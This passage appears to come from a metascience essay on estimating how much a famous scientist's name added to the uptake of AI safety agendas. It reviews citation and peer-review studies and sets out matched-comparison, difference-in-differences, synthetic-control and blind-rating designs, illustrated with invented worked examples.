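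The researcher also needs a comparison group, because new projects start on many topics as a field grows. Suppose a roadmap describes ten agendas and eight of them gain an independent project within two years. If six of ten similar agendas that the roadmap omitted also gain one in that time, the roadmap appears to account for only about two of the eight. With so few agendas, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

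The Alignment Project offers the best opportunity for such a comparison. Its call for proposals offered £15 million, but it reports awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. A researcher could code each project by the idea it uses and note whether that idea was on the fund's list of requested work. A grant for Scientist AI work that was not on the list would be especially informative, because the applicants would have chosen the topic without the fund's prompting. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Bengio advises the fund, so the researcher would also need to check the minutes of the funding decision to see whether he took part.

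## How fame changes the reception of research

An idea may be included in a roadmap, cited or funded partly because of who proposed it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this problem the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He argued that readers judge a paper more kindly when they recognise its author, and that fame also attracts money, equipment and good students, which can make the author's later papers better.

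Merton used the example of the French Academy, which has only forty seats. The forty-first candidate misses the honour but may be almost as good as the fortieth. Comparing winners with people who narrowly missed should therefore show how much recognition comes from the honour itself.

### Papers published before an honour

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, made this comparison using appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a foundation that gives leading American life scientists prestige and large research budgets. Their main analysis covered only papers that the scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. An honour can't improve a paper that is already in print, so if the paper gains citations afterwards, readers must think better of it or be more likely to notice it.

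The study followed 424 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1984 and 2003. For each paper they had published before their appointment, it looked for a match by a scientist who had instead won a respected early-career prize. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have about as many authors, list the two scientists in the same author position, and have gathered citations at almost the same rate up to the appointment. The study found matches for 3,636 papers, about half the total, and excluded self-citations.

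The appointment raised citations by about 12 per cent, according to MIT News, which reported on the published version of the study. The averages in the 2012 working paper imply a similar increase of 11 per cent. By the tenth year after the appointment, the HHMI scientists' papers had gained about 39.6 citations each and their twins 35.7.

Most of the benefit went to papers published in the year just before the appointment. They received about three extra citations in the first year and fewer in each later year, for a total of 24 extra citations over ten years. The average twin had 68 citations. Graphs for older papers show no gain, although a regression shows a smaller one for some of them.

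Among papers from that last year, the size of the boost depended on the paper and its author. The figures below come from adding the coefficients in the regressions by Azoulay and colleagues.

| Comparison | Extra citations a year, first group | Extra citations a year, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-impact journal / higher-impact journal | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| More novel subject / less novel subject | 2.3 | 0.8 |
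| Draws more on other fields / draws less on them | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Author less cited before / author more cited before | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The 0.8 and the 0.9 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. An author's name seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge by, as with a new subject or a little-known journal. Safety agendas fit that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* combines several fields, and nobody can yet test whether Scientist AI would work at full scale. For these agendas, the boost from a famous author could therefore be well above 12 per cent.

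Bengio and Hinton were already among the most cited scientists in the world, but the last row does not show that fame has little effect on how their work is received. It measures only what one more honour adds to an existing reputation. Hinton had been famous for decades when he won the Nobel Prize, so comparing his citations before and after the prize would miss most of the effect of his name. The second counterfactual for an agenda compares a famous author with an unknown one, a much bigger gap than the one between an HHMI investigator and a winner of an early-career prize. Azoulay and colleagues also think the effect may be much larger for people who start with lower status.

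They also tried the more usual method of matching scientists and comparing the papers written after the appointment. The HHMI scientists again came out ahead, but their lead shrank by more than a third when both papers in a pair had to come from the same journal. Much of what looked like the effect of status was probably better work. Anyone who compares Bengio's safety papers with the average safety paper is likely to make the same mistake and attribute to his fame some of the influence that comes from his skill.

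Azoulay and colleagues tentatively concluded that the extra citations were not empty gestures towards a newly honoured colleague, because the mix of people citing the papers hardly changed, except for a slight shift towards researchers in the same field. This is only indirect evidence, since they looked at who cited each paper, not why.

### One manuscript, two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest experiment on how an author's name affects peer review. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the same paper and varied which author they could see. Its two authors, both at Chapman University, were Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate who had 42. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers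 couldn't look up who wrote it.

Smith's name made people more willing to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review it when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 per cent when it named no author and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

To measure the effect on judgement separately, Huber and colleagues also sent invitations with no name and revealed an author only on the manuscript. Otherwise, the name could have changed who agreed to review as well as what they thought. The 313 reviewers in this part of the experiment gave these recommendations:

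| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Reviewers were about ten times as likely to accept the paper outright under Smith's name as under Inoua's. They also rated it higher under Smith's name on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. The effect was just as strong among reviewers with many citations of their own as among those with few.

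The rejection rates for Smith and Inoua differ by 43 percentage points. About 26 of these separate Smith from the anonymous version, and about 17 separate the anonymous version from Inoua. The second counterfactual, how Scientist AI would have fared under an unknown name, therefore partly reflects the penalty for being unknown. Using anonymous copies as the baseline would give a smaller effect for the same famous author.

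These effects are much larger than HHMI's 12 per cent, but the two studies made different comparisons. HHMI investigators and the scientists matched with them were all accomplished, and journals had already published their papers. Huber and colleagues compared a laureate with a little-known researcher, using a manuscript that no journal had accepted. The first Scientist AI paper similarly reached readers as a preprint with a famous name on it, so the larger effects may be the better guide to how it was first received.

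The experiment used only one paper, one journal and one laureate, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in some kind of study. Smith was also famous in economics, the reviewers' own discipline. Huber and colleagues attribute their result to a halo effect, in which people extend a good impression from what they know to what they don't. The effect might extend from cosmology to AI safety, but the experiment didn't test whether fame carries over to another field.

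Recommending a paper also takes far less commitment than adopting an agenda. A reviewer may spend a day on a manuscript and never think about it again, while someone who builds on assistance games for two years has many chances to find out whether the idea works. A famous name therefore probably matters less for deeper forms of influence, such as adopting an agenda, though neither study followed readers that far.

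### Names in computing

Studies of computing are closer to AI safety, and several also find that authors' names matter. Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack on proposals for internet standards. Announcements of the proposals sometimes shortened the author list to "et al.", which hid some names more or less at random. Proposals were downloaded less when a high-status author's name was hidden than when a low-status author's was. Downloads show only that people noticed a proposal, but the shortening changed the visible names and left the text the same.

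Reviewers at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery showed a similar preference. According to *The present and future of peer review*, those who could see names and affiliations were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences, with 21,535 articles in total, and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see who the authors were. An eminent scientist new to AI safety has no record at its venues but a name that reviewers already know, so it is unclear which of these two results would apply.

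Other evidence of status bias is weaker. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found that varying the author's country and university made little difference. This doesn't contradict *Nobel and novice*, because a good university reveals much less about an author than a Nobel Prize does. But *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on prestige are few, often cover only one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

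Leading AI conferences generally hide authors' names from reviewers, which should limit a famous author's advantage in peer review. This helps little once a preprint is online, and not at all when the paper reaches journalists, funders and students.

### Topics linked to prizes

An agenda needs other people to work on it, not just a kind reception for one paper, and researchers do seem to take up research that has won honours. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) followed 11,539 topics linked to 405 prizes in 19 disciplines. They linked a topic to a prize if the winner had begun working on it before the award and had published at least ten papers on it.

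They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. The match covered six yearly measures, including papers, citations, new entrants and the number of highly cited scientists working on the topic. The gap between a prize topic and its matches in year t was

Δₜ = ln(Yₜ) − ln(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is the figure for the prize topic and Ỹₜ is the average for its five matches. For the number of papers, Δ averaged 0.335 ten years after the prize. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, the prize topics were producing 40 per cent more papers than their matches. They also had 33 per cent more citations, 37 per cent more new entrants and 47 per cent more highly cited scientists. The gap opened in the first year after the prize. But only 60 per cent of the prize topics outgrew their own matches, so a prize was far from a guarantee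 of growth.

Jin and colleagues say their test does not show that prizes cause topics to grow. The experts on prize committees may honour a topic because they can see that it is about to grow. Matching topics on past growth can't rule this out, since topics that grew at the same rate in the past can have very different prospects.

Funding did not appear to explain the gap. For 2,853 of the topics, Jin and colleagues had records of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The prize topics had received no more of this funding than their matches before the prize, and the amount stayed flat afterwards. This finding covers only one funder, and it probably does not carry over to AI safety, where governments and foundations have given large sums to the eminent entrants' own organisations.

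The way Jin and colleagues linked prizes to topics matters even more for eminent entrants. Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, so their method would measure growth in that field. It would not attribute to the prize any growth in research on maternal instincts for machines, on which he had published far fewer than ten papers. The study therefore describes what a prize may do for the field in which it was earned, whereas an eminent entrant brings the prestige to a different field. Growth was also larger after prizes for recent work and after discipline-specific prizes. A prize for safety research would fit these findings better than a Turing Award or Nobel Prize for older work.

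Even when a topic grows, newcomers may not adopt the winner's ideas. About 46 per cent of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, and some may have taken different approaches to the same subject. Likewise, a rise in AI safety papers after Bengio entered the field would be weak evidence of Scientist AI's influence.

### When a leading scientist dies

Whether followers stay with a subject is easiest to see when its leader can no longer supply ideas, jobs and references. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at what happened after eminent life scientists died prematurely. Premature deaths are useful for research because they are less likely than retirements or changes of interest to be a response to the state of the field.

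The working-paper version covers the subfields of 452 such scientists. After a star died, the number of papers by their collaborators fell steeply, while papers by people who had never collaborated with them rose by 8.6 per cent on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the subfield. Intellectual, social and resource barriers had made it harder for outsiders to enter.

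The fall in work by collaborators after a leader's death is a reason to be careful when interpreting affiliates' work on an agenda, because an active group may stop when its leader does. But a death also takes away a laboratory, its grants and a co-author, so some collaborators may have stopped because they could not continue, even though they still believed in the approach.

If an author's prominence discourages outsiders, it may partly explain why an agenda has little independent work. Researchers may assume that Bengio's own team will get to the interesting problems first, or that his allies will review their papers. A low independent share would then understate how useful others could find the idea.

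Newcomers from outside the field often took on its mainstream questions with ideas from other domains, according to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a summary by NBER, the American economics institute that issued the working paper. The star's approach may therefore have been lost even though work on the subject continued.

Bengio and Tegmark also differ from the stars in the study because they joined a field that other people had built, whereas the stars were long established in subfields they had shaped. They probably have less power to keep others out, partly because a theorist can start work on provable safety without an expensive laboratory. Bengio's positions on an international report and a funder's advisory board do give him some influence over what the field regards as important.

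### The cost of changing fields

Joining someone else's field has a price of its own. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured it across 25.8 million papers. They recorded how often a paper cites each journal and compared this pattern with the references in the author's earlier work. If a is the list of counts for the earlier work and b is the list for the new paper, then

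pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when the new paper draws on the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when the lists share no journals. The pivot therefore ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

Suppose a physicist's earlier papers made eight references to a physics journal for every two to a mathematics journal. If the next paper has six references to the physics journal, two to the mathematics journal and two to an AI journal, the pivot is 0.05. If it instead has two references to the mathematics journal, eight to the AI journal and none to the physics journal, the pivot is 0.94.

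Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, but only 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it.

Some of this gap exists because researchers who make big moves differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the penalty was weaker but still present. That comparison is more relevant to an eminent entrant because it largely holds constant the author's talent and, over a short period, fame. It suggests that well-known scientists' safety papers will tend to do worse than their papers in their old field.

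In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous evaluator of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty and questioned the use of journals in place of fields. Both points matter for AI safety, because a paper that opens a new area may take many years to gain readers, and journal-based measures work poorly where people publish so much in preprints and on forums.

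The penalty was slightly steeper for scientists later in their careers, which would count against all five eminent entrants. But two other studies make this less certain. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that each standard deviation increase in specialisation raised citations per paper by about 26 per cent. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers, so they may also lose less by branching out. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first twelve years or so, and more than average later on. Switching may benefit older scientists, or having large groups may just make it easier for them to switch. Neither study measured how far people moved, so they don't refute Hill and colleagues, but they are a reason not to add a further deduction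 for age.

Changing fields can also affect how others judge a researcher before any new work appears. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes, which accepted 15 per cent of applicants overall. An average-sized move away from the applicant's earlier field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent of the usual rate. A recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. The recommendation's effect was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance between fields, but it was on two alternative measures.

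Eminent scientists, like doctoral applicants, may benefit from a collaborator who knows the field they are entering. Tegmark wrote his 2023 paper with Omohundro, whose earlier work on the basic drives of AI systems was already familiar to safety researchers. Such a partner can point out literature that a newcomer would miss and reassure readers that the newcomer has understood the problem.

### Fame against distance

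An eminent entrant is both famous and, to some degree, an outsider. Suppose that a safety paper would receive N citations if its author were an unknown researcher already working in the field. As a rough model, the same text by an eminent entrant would receive

N × F × D

where F is the multiplier for fame, probably above 1, and D is the multiplier for coming from another field, probably below 1. If D is 0.7, fame has to add 43 per cent just to make up for it. With F at 1.12, a paper worth 100 citations would receive 78, and the count would understate the appeal of its ideas. With F at 2, it would receive 140, and the count would overstate it.

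No study estimates F or D for AI safety. The 12 per cent from HHMI is the effect of one extra honour on scientists who stayed in their field. The hit rates of 7.4 and 2.2 per cent are chances of reaching the top 5 per cent, which do not translate directly into numbers of citations. Multiplying the published figures would therefore give a precise but meaningless answer. The usual assumption that a famous author's citations must be inflated is neither proven nor disproven.

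D is also likely to be closer to 1 than the raw pivot penalty suggests. Some papers by newcomers receive few citations because they are worse, perhaps because the author has repeated an old mistake or missed an obvious objection. The second counterfactual keeps the text the same, so these flaws remain whoever signs it. Only the part of the penalty that comes from readers neglecting good papers by outsiders belongs in D, and Hill and colleagues' hit rates do not separate that part from the effect of weaker papers.

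The two effects may also act at different points. Smith's name made researchers more willing to open a manuscript, and hiding names reduced downloads, so fame helps an idea get noticed. Distance may matter more later, when a specialist tries to build on a paper and finds that it uses unfamiliar terms or ignores a standard method. An agenda could then get more passing mentions, but less use, than its quality warrants. The survey of citing authors gives some reason to doubt this, because respondents reported more influence from highly cited papers. However, the survey had no question about whether the cited author had changed fields.

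No single correction for fame would suit all five scientists, because their safety agendas differ in how far they depart from their earlier work. Russell's departs little, since he had long been writing about how machines infer people's goals. Bengio's Scientist AI still relies on neural networks and probability, and Aaronson's watermark relies on the theory of pseudorandomness. Tegmark, a physicist proposing machine-checked proofs, probably moved furthest, though he also leads an AI group at MIT. Hinton has no seed paper to measure. If the other four were equally famous, and fame helped less the further they moved from their fields, Russell's citations would be the most inflated and Tegmark's the least. Ranking the agendas by citations would then favour Russell's.

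## Estimating what the famous name added

Nobody appears to have estimated how much a famous name added to the adoption of an AI safety agenda, but economists and sociologists have research designs that could do it. Each design needs a stand-in for Yᵤ, the adoption the same agenda would have had under an unknown name. The stand-in can be a similar agenda proposed by less famous people, the same agenda before a famous scientist backed it, or the same text with the name removed.

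### Matched agendas

The simplest design pairs an eminent entrant's agenda with a similar idea from people who were less famous when they proposed it. The researcher chooses the pairs before seeing any results, counts the independent papers and products that use each idea, and compares the two ideas at the same age. These are plausible pairs for the five proposals:

| Eminent entrant's proposal | Comparison | Weak point of the match |
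|---|---|---|
| Assistance games (2016) | Debate between AIs (2018) | One of debate's authors later became famous |
| Aaronson's watermark (2022) | Kirchenbauer's watermark (2023) | Only Kirchenbauer's had a paper |
| Provable safety (2023) | Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents (2018) | ARIA has funded both |
| Scientist AI (2025) | AI control (2023) | Researchers could test control on existing models at once |
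| Hinton's suggestion (2025) | Byrnes's brain-like AI safety | A research programme against an analogy |

In debate, AI systems argue before a judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Like assistance games, it is a game between people and machines, and it has a first paper that others could build on. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so if a comparison of the two agendas continued to 2026, both would have a famous name attached. Stopping at the end of 2020, before he co-founded the company, would be safer.

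Comparing the two agendas at the same age means comparing the third year of assistance games, which ended in mid-2019, with the third year of debate, which ended in mid-2021, when the field was larger. Suppose 4 of 80 safety papers used assistance games in their third year and 6 of 240 used debate in its third year. Debate would have more papers, but assistance games would have twice the share, at 5 per cent against 2.5. Shares are biased too, in favour of the earlier agenda, because it had fewer rivals.

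Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart met the same difficulty with journal articles in *Status Spillovers*. Two articles of the same age in the same calendar year also have the same publication year, so no data set can vary age, calendar year or publication year alone. Only comparing two ideas that started together would fully solve this. The two watermarks come closest, because they started about two months apart and address the same problem. Comparing their use in products would be fairest, because Aaronson has no paper and is therefore at a disadvantage in citations.

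Studies of prizes can match far more strictly. Jin and colleagues measured the distance between two topics as the average of

(ln Yᵢ − ln Yⱼ)²

over six measures and eleven years, where Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the two topics' figures for the same measure and year. They drew up a list of as many as 40 close candidates for each prizewinning topic, then chose five. Assistance games and Scientist AI had famous authors from the first day, so they have no earlier record to match on.

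Strict matching also leaves few cases to compare. Azoulay and colleagues could match only about half of their papers. Requiring the two scientists to be of the same sex would have cut this to about 30 per cent, and requiring degree dates within a year of each other would have left 10.7 per cent. AI safety has only a few dozen agendas, so every pair will be loosely matched. The gap in influence between the two agendas will then include any difference in the quality of the ideas as well as the effect of the name, and one pair is not enough to separate them.

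### Before and after an endorsement

An agenda that existed before a famous scientist endorsed it can serve as its own comparison. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace back to the 1840s. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that experienced the event:

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

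Here T is the endorsed agenda and C is the average of the comparison agendas. In an invented example, the figures are independent papers that use each agenda in a year:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed agenda | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Average comparison agenda | 10 | 25 | +15 |

The estimated effect is 40 − 15, or 25 papers. This is correct only if the endorsed agenda would also have gained 15 papers without the endorsement, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The two agendas may start at different levels, as long as they would have grown by the same amount without the endorsement. Nobody can check this directly, because the endorsement did happen.

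The estimate also depends on whether "the same way" means the same number of papers or the same percentage. The comparison agendas grew by a factor of 2.5. If the endorsed agenda would have grown by that factor without the endorsement, it would have reached 50 papers, so the endorsement added only 10. Had the comparison agendas reached 35 papers instead of 25, assuming equal growth in papers would give a gain of 15, while assuming equal percentage growth would give a loss of 10. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice makes no difference only under a much stronger condition, which applies to the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average. For safety research, percentages seem the better default, since newcomers to a growing field probably join agendas roughly in proportion to their size. Researchers should commit to one version in advance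 and report both.

The estimate depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the endorsement had no effect before its recorded date, which is doubtful if the scientist gave talks about the idea for a year before publishing. Moving the start date back to the first public talk solves most of this problem. The second is that the endorsement did not affect the comparison agendas, which a study by Reschke and colleagues gives reason to doubt. After scientists were appointed HHMI investigators, papers on subjects close to theirs received about 7 per cent fewer citations a year than unrelated papers from the same journal issues.

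Suppose an endorsement adds 10 citations to an agenda that would have had 100, and takes 7 from a neighbouring agenda that would also have had 100. Comparing the two would overstate the effect as 17. The comparison could also understate the effect, because neighbours' losses shrank or even reversed depending on their ties to the winner and on the area's novelty and prestige. AI safety is a young field, where a famous arrival might draw attention to everyone. A study could use one comparison group close to the endorsed agenda and another far from it, and a large difference between the two estimates would suggest spillover.

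Work on machine-checked proofs about software is probably the best real candidate for this design. It had existed for decades when Tegmark and Omohundro made it the basis of a safety agenda in September 2023. A researcher could count the papers that applied such proofs to AI systems in the several years before and after that date, and compare them with papers that applied other long-established specialities, such as cryptography, to AI safety. The likely problem is that AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs, which would have drawn people to verification even if Tegmark had not been involved.

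### ChatGPT and ideas already on the rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the month of Aaronson's lecture. Comparing the number of watermarking papers before and after the lecture would therefore overstate his influence, because it would include the effect of millions of people suddenly using a chatbot. The field's growth creates a similar problem for later agendas. In the LessWrong analysis, the number of safety papers rose about tenfold from 2023 to 2026, so an agenda that kept the same share of the field would have grown as much.

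Difference-in-differences removes this growth only if it reached every agenda equally, and it almost certainly didn't. ChatGPT helped agendas that researchers could test on language models, but most experiments on assistance games took place in small simulated worlds. Comparing assistance games with interpretability after 2022 could therefore make it look as if Russell's name had reduced the agenda's influence. A fair comparison needs agendas that had about as much to gain from language models as the endorsed one.

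Eminent scientists may also choose ideas that are already gaining popularity. Suppose that an agenda has 5, 10 and 20 papers in the three years before a famous scientist endorses it and 40 in the year after, while the comparison agendas stay at 10 throughout. The formula gives an effect of 20 papers, although the agenda has only kept doubling each year. A researcher can detect this mistake by pretending that the endorsement came a year earlier. The same formula then gives an effect of 10 papers, even though nobody had endorsed the agenda yet.

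A flat trend before the endorsement is reassuring, but the scientist may still have foreseen that the idea would take off. A scientist of Bengio's standing sees drafts and hears about results months before other people do, and may back an idea because its best paper is about to appear. Azoulay and colleagues had the same worry about prize committees, which is one reason they compared winners with people who had already won other prizes. The equivalent here would be to compare endorsed ideas with ones that an eminent scientist seriously considered but did not choose. Nobody seems to keep a list of these, but an interviewer could ask the scientist about them.

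### Synthetic control

Often no single agenda resembles the endorsed one, but a mixture of several does. The synthetic control method builds that mixture. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, gives the example of German reunification, where the stand-in for West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. The estimate for the endorsed agenda in year t is

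effectₜ = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + w_J Y_Jₜ)

where Y₁ₜ to Y_Jₜ are the figures for the J comparison agendas. The weights w cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researcher picks the weights that make the mixture track the endorsed agenda as closely as possible before the endorsement, then leaves them alone.

The next table gives invented shares of the safety corpus. Here a mixture of half and half fits exactly, as real data never would.

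| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed agenda | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| First comparison | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Second comparison | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Half of each | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The famous name added an estimated 0.8 percentage points, or 40 papers in a corpus of 5,000. Neither comparison agenda alone would have produced this estimate.

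Abadie lists conditions that will be hard to meet with safety agendas. The mixture should track the endorsed agenda over a long period, because a close fit can arise by luck when there are many candidates and only a few early years of data. The three years in the table are far too few. No average of the other agendas can match one that is larger than all of them. Small effects are also undetectable in noisy data, a serious problem here because one productive doctoral student can double an agenda's output.

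The method's weights depend only on data from before the event, so somebody could calculate a mixture for every existing agenda each January and publish the weights. If a Nobel laureate endorsed one of the agendas that summer, the comparison would already be fixed, so no one could adjust it to get a preferred result.

### One agenda and nine comparisons

To judge whether an estimated effect could be chance, the researcher runs a placebo test. Each comparison agenda takes a turn as the supposedly endorsed one, with a mixture of its own. For each agenda j, the researcher divides the typical error of its mixture after the endorsement date by the typical error before it, and calls the ratio rⱼ. With the endorsed agenda as number 1 and J comparisons,

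p = (number of agendas with rⱼ ≥ r₁) / (J + 1)

The p-value calculation always includes the endorsed agenda itself, so with nine comparison agendas the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, or 0.10. No effect, however large, could reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, which requires at least 19 comparison agendas. A threshold of 0.01 requires at least 99. Adding unsuitable agendas to reach these numbers would spoil the comparison.

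Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, partly overcame this limit with a test that leaves out two cases at a time instead of one. This produces many more reference results and a finer scale of p-values. In a well-known study of a Californian tobacco law, with 39 states, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026, and theirs gives 0.024. But for ten agendas and a 0.05 threshold, their proof guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 10 per cent. In their simulations, which used 30 states, the actual rate was often below the guaranteed maximum.

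Both tests also assume that the famous scientist was equally likely to endorse any of the agendas. The scientist might instead have been three times as likely to pick the agenda that was about to take off as any one of the other nine. The endorsed agenda would then have a 3/12 chance of ranking first even if the endorsement had no effect, so the p-value would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. Lei and Sudijono recommend reporting how uneven the choice would have to be to overturn a result. To overturn the tobacco law result, a state's chance of being the one treated would have to differ from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4.

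Pooling the cases of several eminent scientists would help more than refining the test. If two endorsed agendas each ranked first against their own set of nine comparison agendas, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1/100. This is true only if the two cases are independent, but Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have signed the same papers and taken money from some of the same funders.

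### Blind rating

An experiment on readers avoids the shortage of agendas, because one proposal can have hundreds of raters. It would have five steps:

1. Rewrite several proposals at the same length and in the same style, without project names or references to the authors' earlier work.
2. Give each rater a version at random, with no author, a famous author or a little-known author on the cover.
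3. Ask for scores on soundness and importance, and whether the rater would spend six months working on the idea.
4. Ask who the rater thinks wrote it.
5. Subtract the average score without a name from the average score with the famous one.

The comparison includes a little-known author because, in the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, the paper did worse with an unknown name than with no name. That experiment avoided lying to reviewers by showing them only one of the paper's two real co-authors. The same method would work for the 2016 paper on assistance games, since a cover page could truthfully name either Russell or Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student. It would have worked better in 2016, because Hadfield-Menell now has a reputation of his own.

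Well-known ideas are hard to disguise. Most safety researchers who read about a non-agentic AI that explains the world and vetoes dangerous actions will think of Bengio, whatever the cover page leaves out. If a share g of the blind group recognises the author and reacts as if the name were there, then

true gap = observed gap / (1 − g)

If 60 per cent of the blind raters correctly guessed whose idea they were rating (g = 60 per cent), a true gap of 1 point on a ten-point scale would appear as 0.4. Correcting for this assumes that a name affects raters who recognise the idea as much as those who don't. Dropping the raters who guessed correctly would be worse, because it would remove the best-informed raters from the blind group only.

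The number of raters is another obstacle. If scores typically vary by 2 points, detecting a gap of half a point with 80 per cent reliability takes about 250 ratings of each version, or 750 for three versions. If each person gave one rating, that would require more people than the estimated 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research. About 125 people could supply the ratings if each judged six proposals, but the result would be an average over the six and would give little information about any one of them.

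Funders could run the cleanest test of a famous name's effect because they see proposals before anyone else has heard of them. A fund could hide the names from a random half of its reviewers and compare the two sets of scores. Showing every reviewer the anonymous text first and the name afterwards would be easier, but it would probably underestimate the effect because people dislike changing a score they have just given.

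Blind scores measure first impressions, which are very different from adoption, but they could still improve the matched design. If expert raters gave Scientist AI and AI control similar blind scores, a later gap in adoption would be harder to attribute to better ideas.

A statistical model might take less work than a blind rating, but it wouldn't separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of a good idea. In *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications*, Balzer and Benlahlou (2024) predicted the citations of more than 14 million biomedical papers without using authors or journals. They used features such as the paper's length, its number of references and their average age, and they report fairly accurate predictions. If a model of this kind, refitted to AI safety, predicted 60 citations for a seed paper that received 150, the other 90 would include the effect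 of the idea's quality as well as any effect of the name.

### A profile instead of an index

Researchers can apply these designs to citations, money, people or products, and may get a different result for each. Combining the results into one score would make agendas easy to rank, but the ranking would depend on choices that have nothing to do with the agendas.

Suppose agenda A scores 0.8 on citations and 0.2 on funding, while agenda B scores 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 is the score of the leading agenda on each measure. With equal weights, A leads by 0.50 to 0.45. If funding counts double, B leads by 0.50 to 0.40. The two agendas tie when funding has five-ninths of the total weight, and no fact about AI safety determines whether funding should have more or less weight than that.

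The scale can also reverse the order. If a new agenda has twice the funding of the previous leader, every other funding score halves, leaving A with 0.1 and B with 0.3. With funding still counting double, A now leads by 0.33 to 0.30, although neither agenda's papers or funding have changed.

A profile reports each measure separately, so readers would see that agenda A has many citations but little funding and that agenda B has the reverse. They could then check whether researchers are citing A without working on it, and whether B has one generous donor. Each line should give a range, an independent share, and the comparison behind any estimate of the name's effect.

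The Leiden Manifesto, ten principles that Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and three colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, supports this approach. It says that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it, that comparisons should allow for differences between fields, and that evaluators should avoid false precision. The people being evaluated should also be able to check the data. For safety agendas, that would mean letting Russell's and Bengio's groups correct the lists of affiliated people and qualifying papers before anyone publishes a result.

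The manifesto recommends using several indicators instead of one, partly because people change their behaviour once a number matters to them. It gives the example of Australia, which in the 1990s funded universities largely by how many papers they published. The number of papers rose, but the additional ones appeared in less-cited journals.

The independent share would also be easy to manipulate. If funders rewarded it, an eminent scientist could thank collaborators in the acknowledgements instead of making them co-authors, and could pass grants through an intermediary to keep the recipients unaffiliated. The share would then rise even though the same people were doing the same work. A count of groups that had changed direction would be harder to inflate, because it requires dated records from before the agenda appeared. Anyone publishing these measures regularly should expect the easily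 manipulated ones to become unreliable first, and should check a sample by hand each year to see whether high scores still mean the same thing.
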